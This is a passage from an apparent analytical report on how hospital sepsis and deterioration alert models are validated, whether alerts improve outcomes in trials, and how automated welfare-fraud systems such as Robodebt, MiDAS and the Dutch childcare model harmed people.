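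The Epic model's reliance on doctors' orders explains only part of the fall in its AUROC. Early in a stay, records also hold less information and the illness is less advanced. To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell when they discarded the later scores, from 0.60 to 0.51. Early prediction is therefore hard for both models, but the Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the simple one. Its use of orders seems to account for the extra drop.

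This is a strict test, since a doctor may order fluids or a lactate test without suspecting sepsis. Counting every score before the formal onset is too lenient. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the onset under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research. A model that flags sepsis three hours before that onset may therefore still be late, although clinicians reading a case description are probably quicker to suspect sepsis than a doctor with 20 other patients.

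### The second version and its differences between hospitals

Epic released a second version in 2022, a machine-learning model that a hospital can train further on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used this version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

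Wong and colleagues chose a threshold at each site that gave a sensitivity of 60%, which makes the other figures comparable.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before formal onset | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |
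| Median lead time before staff's first order | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |
| Sepsis cases without a usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version performed better than the original at every site. On the same patients, the original had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%. The new version also depends less on what staff have already noticed. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. At Oregon, though, about two-thirds of the apparent lead time disappeared.

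One hospital's results may not hold at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. The site with the best AUROC also doesn't have the best precision. The score separates patients with sepsis from those without it better at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth, so a larger share of its alerts are false.

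The 60% covers only some of the sepsis cases, as the last row of the table shows. In the first hour, the model gives no reliable score until the laboratory has reported a blood count, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, the remaining patients made up 70% of all sepsis cases, and the model caught 60% of them, or about 42% of the total. The same calculation gives 54% at Emory.

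At Oregon, a quarter of the alerts counted as correct came more than 81 hours before the onset of sepsis. A high score on Monday counts as correct if the patient develops sepsis on Thursday, even though the score may have had nothing to do with the later infection. When Wong and colleagues counted a score as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, just 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were correct. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce their number, but precision would remain low.

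#### Why the model looks better in some hospitals

Michigan and Oregon have the most sepsis and the lowest AUROCs. The original model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Wong and colleagues suggest that infections patients catch outside hospital are easier to predict than those that develop during a complicated stay.

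The mix of patients probably matters too. The median visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with about a day at Michigan and Oregon, so the first two sites had many patients who went home from the emergency department. These patients are easy to tell apart from those with sepsis, so including them raises the AUROC without making the model any better on the wards.

Dutta and colleagues' data show how large this effect can be. They ran the second version at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals for five and a half months in 2024. Its overall AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3. But in 68% of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, which is the more relevant figure for a ward manager.

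Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test that Kamran and colleagues had devised. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores before the first lactate order. They conclude that the model does not perform significantly worse before staff recognise sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the fall to 0.75. With the lactate cut-off, precision averaged over all thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the cut-off also changed the mix of patients, so the fall in AUROC may not be due to the missing orders alone.

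The problem could return with newer systems. Dutta and colleagues expect that language models which process doctors' and nurses' notes may improve sepsis prediction, for example by extracting a recorded suspicion of infection. Because that suspicion is the staff's own judgement, a model that uses it might score very well in an ordinary validation and still never flag sepsis before the doctor who wrote the note suspected infection.

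### Simple scores against machine learning

Long before these models, nurses added up points for abnormal vital signs. One such score, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), uses measurements such as breathing rate, pulse and blood pressure, and a nurse can calculate it on paper. A complex model should at least perform better than this score.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared how well six scores predicted a patient's transfer from a ward to intensive care, or death on the ward, within 24 hours. The study covered 362,926 stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals between 2019 and 2023. One of these events occurred in 4.6% of stays.

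| Score | Type | AUROC | Median lead time at the high-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, version 5 | AI | 0.895 | 11 h |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 6 h |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 8 h |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 0 h |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 1 h |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Points | 0.757 | 5 h |

Two of the three commercial AI scores did no better than NEWS, which a nurse can calculate by hand. The Epic Deterioration Index had a lower AUROC than NEWS and the lowest precision of all six scores, so a hospital that replaced NEWS with it would have had more false alerts. The next section returns to this index because hospitals have linked it to response teams.

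These lead times are not comparable with those for sepsis, because Wong and colleagues took the median over only the cases that the model caught, while Edelson and colleagues counted every missed event as zero hours. The second method is closer to what a hospital would experience. Under it, a median of zero for the Rothman Index means that at least half the patients who deteriorated got no useful alert at that threshold.

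At the moderate threshold, the Epic index had a median lead time of 31 hours, the same as NEWS, but only 6.3% of its alerts were correct. The advantage of eCART, the better model, was mainly a lighter workload at this threshold. It would have flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS while catching 66 fewer of the 16,693 deteriorations.

eCART's lead deserves some caution. Four of the researchers, including Edelson and Churpek, are also among the developers who published *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. They calculated eCART and the points-based scores afterwards from stored data, whereas the figures for the Epic and Rothman scores were those that the live software had recorded. Live software can suffer from delays and missing data that a later calculation avoids.

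#### When a better AUROC changes little

The Danish preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits* examines how much benefit a higher AUROC brings. It covers 2.16 million admissions to 15 hospitals from 2018 to 2023 and compares NEWS with a machine-learning model that also uses laboratory results and medical history. For predicting death within 24 hours, the model had an AUROC of 0.932 and NEWS had 0.902.

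The preprint then compares the scores by net benefit, which puts hits and false alerts on one scale:

net benefit = (hits − false alerts × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

Here t is the lowest risk at which staff think a check is worthwhile, as in the cost rule from the section on statistical theory. At a t of 5%, 19 false alerts cancel out one correct alert.

By this measure, the machine-learning model correctly identified at most 1.8 more patients per 10,000 than NEWS did. The preprint calls this gain marginal. Across all 2.16 million admissions, it would mean up to about 390 more patients identified in five years, though identifying a dying patient does not necessarily save them. The average could also hide a larger gain in a small group. If the whole benefit fell on the sickest 2% of patients, the gain among them would be up to 90 per 10,000, and a hospital might sensibly use the model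 only for them.

The simplest change was to drop blood pressure and temperature from NEWS and add age and sex. This version had an AUROC of 0.908, slightly higher than the full score's.

The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. Edelson and colleagues predicted transfers to intensive care as well as deaths. Together these are more common than deaths alone, so a better model can catch more cases. They also counted avoided alerts separately, whereas net benefit gives false alerts little weight when t is low. A hospital whose nurses are struggling with alerts may reasonably give avoided alerts more weight than the formula does.

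### Changes over time

Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, tested eCART at 21 hospitals in three health systems, first on stored records from 2009 to 2023 and then live in 2023 and 2024. The overall AUROC fell from 0.834 to 0.828, but it rose in two of the three systems, from 0.872 to 0.873 and from 0.807 to 0.817, and fell in the third, from 0.861 to 0.855. The overall figure fell mainly because the system with the lowest AUROC supplied 57% of the stored scores but 80% of the live ones.

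AUROC differed between health systems by up to 0.065, much more than it changed over time. Differences in how staff keep records may be one cause. The most important input to eCART is the patient's highest breathing rate in the past day, and the health system with the lowest AUROC had the most gaps in its breathing-rate data. NEWS, which also uses breathing rate, performed worst there too.

Dutta and colleagues checked the second Epic sepsis model week by week and found no drift, but their test lasted less than six months, and many hospitals were still using Epic's 2018 model seven years after its release. A hospital that monitors only the AUROC could also miss a sudden, large increase in alerts that staff would notice at once. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the original sepsis model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well, even though the number of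 alerts differed greatly.

### What happens after the alert

Dutta and colleagues tested the model silently, storing its scores without showing them to anyone. This kept the alerts from altering the recorded outcomes, but also from helping patients. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against false alerts, the model would have flagged about 250 visits a day across the nine hospitals, about 29 of them with sepsis. If each check took ten minutes, staff would spend about 42 hours a day on them. A silent test cannot show whether staff would keep up these checks or whether the 29 patients would get antibiotics sooner.

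Wong and colleagues tested a live system, but they compared its scores with diagnoses and did not measure whether fewer patients died. A live alert may also lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Because those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, the alert can help a patient meet that definition, which makes the alert appear correct. The share of patients with sepsis didn't change after the new version went live, which suggests that this effect was small. However, the older model had already been issuing alerts at all four sites, so the same effect may have influenced the earlier share.

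The definition also reintroduces the selective labels problem for the patients a warning system could help most. If clinicians miss a patient's sepsis and don't order the culture and antibiotics, the records contain no case of sepsis, so a correct alert for that patient counts as false.

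## Trials and before-and-after studies of whether alerts improve outcomes

Researchers test whether alerts help by comparing patients whose staff received them with patients whose staff did not. The more similar the two groups are, the more the comparison shows about the alerts' effect.

### Randomised trials

Randomised trials compare the most closely matched groups, because any differences between them at the start are due to chance. Two early randomised trials of automated warnings on general hospital wards found no reduction in deaths or transfers to intensive care.

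The alerts in the first trial predicted deaths well. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013) reports that 244 of 2,353 patients with an alert died, compared with 206 of 17,678 without one, a risk 8.9 times as high. The system flagged 12% of patients, including 54% of those who died. But flagged patients were just as likely to die or need intensive care when the system notified a nurse as they were in the control group.

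The second trial, from 2014, sent the alerts to a rapid response team, specially trained staff who can be called to any ward. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* covers 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. When the team received the alerts, 17.8% of patients were transferred to intensive care, compared with 18.2% when the software hid the alerts. The trial was too small to show whether the alerts affected transfers. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true effect could be anywhere from 7 fewer transfers per 100 patients to 6 more.

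More advanced models don't guarantee better outcomes. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites CoMET, a randomised trial in which giving staff a display of each patient's AI-predicted risk did not improve outcomes. It also cites a recent Cochrane review of conventional warning scores and response teams, which concluded that they may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths. So although NEWS is hard for AI models to beat on accuracy, there is little proof that such scores save lives.

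#### CONCERN

The CONCERN trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, had a much better result. CONCERN is a machine-learning system that tracks how often and when nurses check a patient and write notes. A nurse who keeps going back to a patient is probably worried, so the system turns this pattern into an hourly risk score for the whole care team.

The year-long trial covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units in two health systems. It was cluster-randomised, meaning that whole units were randomly assigned to use CONCERN or not. Randomising individual patients would have worked badly, because a nurse who learns to act on the scores may treat other patients differently too.

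NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the average stay in the units with CONCERN was also more than half a day shorter, and patients there were about 25% more likely to go to intensive care.

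Columbia, whose researchers led the trial, says that CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. CONCERN measures nurses' own behaviour, so it was not necessarily two days ahead of the staff. Deaths still fell, presumably because the alerts told doctors, who could move patients to intensive care, about the nurses' worries. An alert can therefore help even if someone on the ward already suspects the problem, as long as it reaches a person who can do more about it. A test like Kamran and colleagues' of the Epic sepsis model, which discarded every score from after staff began to act, might miss this benefit and make CONCERN look useless.

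The main reservation is that the trial ran largely in the environment where CONCERN was developed, as Kim and colleagues point out. Nurses elsewhere may keep records differently, and the system relies mainly on those records. A drop in deaths of around 40% is also surprisingly large for a score shown on a screen, so a second trial in unrelated hospitals would be very valuable.

#### SCREEN

The SCREEN trial tested a much simpler alert for sepsis at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2021. The alert used no machine learning. It went off when a patient had at least two of the three signs in the qSOFA rule (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state).

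*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the protocol for the SCREEN trial, describes a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the alert but chance decides the order. For the first two months, the software calculated alerts on all 45 wards but showed them to nobody. The alerts then became visible on five more wards every two months. During most of the trial, some wards had visible alerts and others did not, so the researchers could separate the effect of the alerts from changes that affected every ward, such as a new treatment.

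HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that, among 60,055 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with visible alerts. Staff were also 30% more likely to test a flagged patient's lactate within 12 hours and more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluids. These changes in care make the lower risk of death more believable because they suggest how the alerts could have caused it.

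Patients in the group with visible alerts may have been somewhat less ill to begin with. According to HealthDay, the software flagged 14.6% of them and 17.6% of the other group. Visible alerts should hardly affect this share, because staff can't respond to a patient's first alert until it has appeared. The pandemic could be a reason for the difference, since *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that some wards took over the care of COVID-19 patients during the study. The 15% figure is statistically adjusted, which should remove some of this imbalance but perhaps not all of it.

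The trial also recorded more kidney replacement therapy, more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment. It is unclear whether the alerts caused these problems. If they did, a false sepsis alert can harm patients as well as take a few minutes to check.

#### A trial still to report

DeepCARS, a Korean AI system, predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs. Kim and colleagues cite a nonrandomised trial in which in-hospital deaths were 35% lower with the system. They have now run a stepped-wedge trial at four hospitals, which finished recruiting in March 2026, and they expect the main results in 2027. Their paper's affiliations include VUNO, which makes DeepCARS.

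The trial was sized on the assumption that DeepCARS would reduce cardiac arrests among flagged patients by 40%, from 6.7% to about 4%. A 20% reduction would still be valuable, but a trial of this size could easily miss it. Four hospitals are also very few to randomise, because anything unusual at one of them can affect the overall result.

### Patients just above and below a threshold

Without randomisation, researchers can still make a fairly close comparison between patients who score just above an alert's threshold and those who score just below it. This is called a regression discontinuity design. Gallo and colleagues (2024) used it in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a study of four general medicine units in a US hospital that used the Epic Deterioration Index. The index scores patients from 0 to 100, and the threshold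 was 65. A patient who scores 66 is hardly sicker than one who scores 64, but only the first triggers an alert. If the two groups fare differently, the alert is the likely reason.

The main analysis included only 963 of the 9,938 patients admitted to these units during the study. At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients with an escalation (a call to the response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the benefit could be very small or very large.

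The width of the window around the threshold also affects the result. A wider window includes more patients, but they are less alike. Gallo and colleagues found an improvement with every window they tried, but the confidence intervals for the wider ones included zero. Adding patients normally narrows the interval, so the estimated benefit was probably smaller with the wider windows.

Fewer escalations don't necessarily mean healthier patients. In the CONCERN trial, transfers to intensive care rose while deaths fell, and those extra transfers would have counted as a failure by Gallo and colleagues' measure. Gallo and colleagues' alert also had the nurse and doctor discuss the patient together. Those discussions may have replaced some calls to the response team, which would lower the number of escalations even if no patient's condition improved. Gallo and colleagues found no statistically significant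 fall in deaths.

The result also applies only to patients with scores near 65, so it can't show whether an alert helps someone with a score of 90, whom staff are probably watching closely anyway.

### Before and after the alerts

Many hospitals compare the months before and after they switch on their alerts. Thomas Nahass and colleagues studied the Epic Deterioration Index this way at 11 hospitals of RWJBarnabas Health, a health system in New Jersey, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarises the study, which covers 23,132 high-risk patients. Their death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a call to the response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

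The extra calls are unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. For every 100 high-risk patients, there were 12.2 more stays with a call and 4.5 fewer deaths. To explain the whole fall, more than a third of the extra calls would have had to prevent a death, which is hard to believe of any hospital intervention. Some patients who would have had a call anyway probably got it sooner, which may explain some of the remaining fall.

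A change in the mix of patients accounts for another part of the apparent improvement. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment for differences in risk, so the differences that the researchers could measure account for roughly a quarter of the fall. Patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

A change in which patients count as high-risk can itself lower the death rate among them. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 high-risk patients, of whom 231 die. It then starts recording vital signs more thoroughly, which pushes 242 less seriously ill patients over the threshold, and all of these survive. The death rate falls from 23.1% to 18.6%, although the same number of patients die. This is an extreme example, and risk adjustment should catch some of the effect. Counting deaths among all admitted patients is safer, because a change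 in who gets a high score can't affect that total.

Other changes at these hospitals could also have saved lives. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* reported in 2024 that the health system had introduced a sepsis alert and begun reviewing patient deaths. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the system was still in the last stages of moving its hospitals to Epic's record system, with completion due in October 2024.

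The health system could have produced stronger evidence at little extra cost. It piloted the alerts at one hospital and then extended them to the other ten. If it had added those ten in random order over about a year, it would have run a stepped-wedge trial like SCREEN.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients with sepsis treated before and after nurses in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego began to see alerts from a model called COMPOSER. Among the 6,217 patients, the reported death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower after the alerts began. But the alerts may have prompted more testing and led doctors to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate among patients with sepsis even if the alerts saved no lives. The earlier period also began in January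 2021, during a severe wave of COVID-19 in California, so the death rate might have fallen without COMPOSER.

Published successes probably give too favourable a picture of alerts, since a hospital that sees no change has less reason to write a paper. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary that praises the COMPOSER study, says that few medical AI models get beyond tests on past data. Even fewer have shown a meaningful benefit in randomised trials.

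### Fast and slow responses to the same alert

A widely quoted figure for TREWS, a sepsis alert system developed at Johns Hopkins University, is 18.7% fewer deaths. It compares patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. Both groups had the alert, so the comparison can't show whether installing TREWS reduces deaths.

It may not show the benefit of a fast response either. Suppose that 1,000 patients trigger an alert and that how quickly doctors confirm it doesn't affect survival. Half the patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death. The other half have several illnesses and a 20% risk. Doctors quickly confirm 80% of the obvious cases but only 40% of the complicated ones.

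| | Obvious cases | Complicated cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 400 | 200 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 100 | 300 | 70 | 17.5% |

Deaths are 24% lower in the first group, even though fast confirmation saved nobody. The bias can also go the other way: if doctors hurry to the patients who look worst, a fast response will seem less useful than it is. Researchers can adjust for how ill the patients were, but the records may not contain everything the doctor saw at the bedside. They may also have little information about how busy the ward was, which matters because a ward with time to answer alerts probably gives better care in other ways.

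### Accurate predictions without much benefit

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each student's chance of graduating on time and labeled the student low, moderate or high risk. Juan Perdomo and other researchers evaluated the system in 2023. They found that it ranked students accurately by risk, but its effect on graduation was uncertain. It may have raised graduation rates slightly, though they could not rule out that it had no effect.

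The most likely explanation is that schools did not have to do anything in particular after receiving a score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did for the students. A teacher may also have known for months that a student with poor grades and many absences was in trouble. In that case, the school learned nothing new from the score and still needed money, staff and a programme that worked.

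Perdomo and his colleagues also argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently without individual scores, by choosing schools and districts with high dropout rates, because at-risk students are concentrated there.

*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early warning systems in schools can reduce chronic absence and course failure. These problems may be easier to change than graduation rates, since a school can phone a parent after a few missed days, while graduation depends on years of schooling and on much that happens outside school.

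### How a mediocre score can accompany fewer deaths

The Deterioration Index is not an especially good predictor. Its average AUROC is 0.79 in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, and it did worse than NEWS in Edelson and colleagues' comparison. Yet both Gallo and colleagues and the New Jersey researchers reported better outcomes after staff began to use it. Even if rival explanations account for some of that, the results are less strange than they look, because detection is only one of the steps between an alert and a life saved:

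deaths prevented = patients at risk × share flagged × share whose care changes × share saved by the change

Suppose 400 patients are at risk of dying. One system flags 80% of them, but staff change the care of only 5% of those flagged. Another system flags 40%, and staff change the care of half of those flagged. If changing care saves one patient in ten, the first system prevents 1.6 deaths and the second prevents eight. Doubling either system's sensitivity would at most double its benefit, but getting staff to respond more often could multiply the first system's benefit many times.

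The AUROC also averages over thresholds that a hospital may never use. In New Jersey, the response team received alerts only for patients in the highest-risk category. Before the programme, nearly a quarter of the high-risk patients died, so staff who responded to an alert would often have found someone seriously ill, even if the index was poor at ranking everyone else.

At its high-risk threshold, the index gives a median lead time of one hour. That is little use to a ward nurse who must first find a doctor, but it can be enough for a response team, which could be at the bedside within minutes. Edelson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of starting to deteriorate.

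The studies differ in who received the alert and what that person was meant to do.

| Study | Who received the alert | Expected response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 trial | A nurse | Left to the nurse | No fewer deaths or transfers |
| 2014 trial | Response team | Left to the team | No clear change in transfers |
| CoMET | Anyone who looked at the display | None | No improvement |
| CONCERN | The whole care team | Left to the team | Fewer deaths |
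| SCREEN | Nurses and doctors | Acknowledge the alert | Fewer deaths |
| Gallo and colleagues | A nurse and a doctor | Discuss the patient together | Fewer escalations, no clear change in deaths |
| New Jersey | Response team | Assess the patient | Fewer deaths, but no control group |

The programmes that reached several people or asked for a definite response generally did better, but the pattern is loose. The 2014 trial doesn't fit it well, though that trial was small. CONCERN doesn't fit perfectly either, because its staff could ignore the score.

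Training may matter as much as who receives the alerts. NEJM Journal Watch notes that staff in the SCREEN trial were taught about the alerts and how to respond, and the New Jersey hospitals also trained their clinicians. Gallo and colleagues' result also comes from a model, an alert and a shared workflow used together. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the protocol for a similar programme, explains why the workflow needed planning. Doctors spent most of the day moving between units with a phone, while nurses stayed in one unit with a computer, so an alert could easily reach one without the other.

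For an alert to improve outcomes, staff must also have an effective way to respond. For sepsis, they can give antibiotics and fluids within the hour, and in the SCREEN trial orders for fluids more than doubled. There is no comparable treatment for students at risk of dropping out of school.

If most of the benefit comes from training and a fast response, a hospital might do just as well with a simpler score such as NEWS. One of the New Jersey study's senior researchers credited the fall in deaths to "the partnership around the algorithm". But the study didn't include hospitals that combined the same training and response team with a simpler score, so it can't show how much the algorithm added. Kim and colleagues' trial in Korea comes closer to testing this, because its hospitals already had response teams and conventional warning scores, and each one set the DeepCARS threshold to produce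 about as many alerts as before. If cardiac arrests fall there, the most likely reason will be that the AI system was better at picking which patients the same teams should visit.

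## Case reports from public institutions

Trials measure average effects but rarely trace what one wrong alert did to one person. Inquiries, audits and lawsuits can do this, because investigators read the emails and question the staff. Two of the best-documented cases involve only a comparison between two sets of records, without AI.

### Mismatched records treated as proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly totals. To compare the two, the scheme divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in each fortnight. If this average was higher than the reported earnings, the person had to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government raised a debt against those who couldn't.

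Suppose a student works full-time for half a year, earns A$26,000, and then claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging the earnings over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000. But the two records are consistent, because someone can earn A$26,000 in a year and nothing in 13 of its fortnights. The student's reports conflict only with the average, which doesn't match the student's earnings in any fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the public inquiry into robodebt, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Many people with part-time or irregular work don't have stable earnings, and averaging suits students especially badly because each tax year covers parts of two academic years.

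A mismatch like this can be a reason to ask an employer for payroll records. Robodebt instead made recipients disprove the debt, so the people who had to check the alerts had the least access to the evidence.

Outside checks didn't stop Robodebt either. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examines the roles of lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner, all of which might have ended the scheme but "did not or could not". According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme continued. Each ruling helped only one person, and the scheme ended only after the government conceded in a November 2019 court case that a debt calculated by averaging was unlawful.

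By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports. That is roughly A$4,000 each. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, says that the government reduced all debts raised by averaging to zero in 2020. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's finding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

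#### From a mismatch to an accusation of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency went further, treating some mismatches as fraud. From late 2013, its computer system, MiDAS, compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. If the two disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant questions, often through an online account the person no longer used, and could issue a finding of fraud if no answer came. But a mismatch can result from an employer's typing error or a claimant's honest mistake, and neither record contains evidence of intent, which fraud requires.

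Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015, and that 93% of those the state reviewed were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate applies to cases the computer system had decided, so applying it to every fraud finding of the period is risky. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a further review of about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015, in which the agency reversed 47.5% of those it re-examined in early 2017. Precision, the measure used for other systems, was therefore 7% in the first batch and 52.5% in the second.

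Nobody at the agency had to confirm an automated finding before it took effect. The news site Bridge Michigan describes MiDAS as designed to operate without human oversight. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people had received fines of tens of thousands of dollars, and that the agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. The state's auditor found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. Claimants need this explanation to help catch errors, because they can't point out the wrong figure if they don't know which figures disagree.

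By August 2017, Michigan was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the state Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The state later awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

#### Why rule-based systems still matter for AI

Robodebt and MiDAS followed fixed rules that people had written, so they are not evidence of how accurate machine learning is. They are still relevant to AI because the damage came after detection, when an institution treated a discrepancy as a debt or a crime. A better detector doesn't remove that step. Language models can compare far more kinds of record than these systems could, but they also report many false conflicts.

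An AI system may be even harder to stop. The averaging scheme lasted four years, although anyone with a calculator could work through the student's case and see why averaging was wrong, and tribunal members repeatedly did so. When a learned model combines dozens of factors, an accused person has no such calculation to check.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority used a model that scored applications for childcare benefits by their risk of fraud or error. Unlike Robodebt, it was a learning system. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the model adapted over time with no meaningful human oversight and flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals.

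A Dutch civil servant reviewed flagged cases by hand and knew that the system had given the family a high score, but received no explanation and couldn't tell whether the reason was a missing invoice or a foreign passport. In Britain, by contrast, the reviewer of a Universal Credit advance doesn't know that a model picked the case.

Because of the selective labels problem, a model trained on the results of such investigations can reinforce its own mistaken predictions. If it flags more foreign families for investigation, investigators will find more errors among them, even if errors are equally common in every group.

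Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, and that the scandal led the Dutch government to resign in 2021. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The model was only partly responsible for this harm. It selected people for checks, but officials decided to treat small errors as fraud and to demand back whole years of benefits. Under a milder policy, the same biased alerts would still have been unfair, but they would have ruined far fewer families.

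### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to score welfare applications on whether they should be investigated. An investigation can involve requests for bank statements or even a home visit. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

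The system had extensive safeguards. None of the model's 15 features directly recorded an applicant's gender, nationality or age, and staff could see how each feature affected the score. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged case was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the application. Staff also had training and written instructions to counter automation bias.

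#### Measuring fairness

The city shared its code and aggregate results with journalists, who published their analysis in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The original model produced the following results by nationality.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
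| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Innocent non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to get an alert than innocent Dutch ones, but alerts about non-Dutch applicants were also more likely to be right. Both can be true because the figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as deserving an investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. Those labels came from earlier staff decisions, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation, so caseworkers' bias may explain part of the difference.

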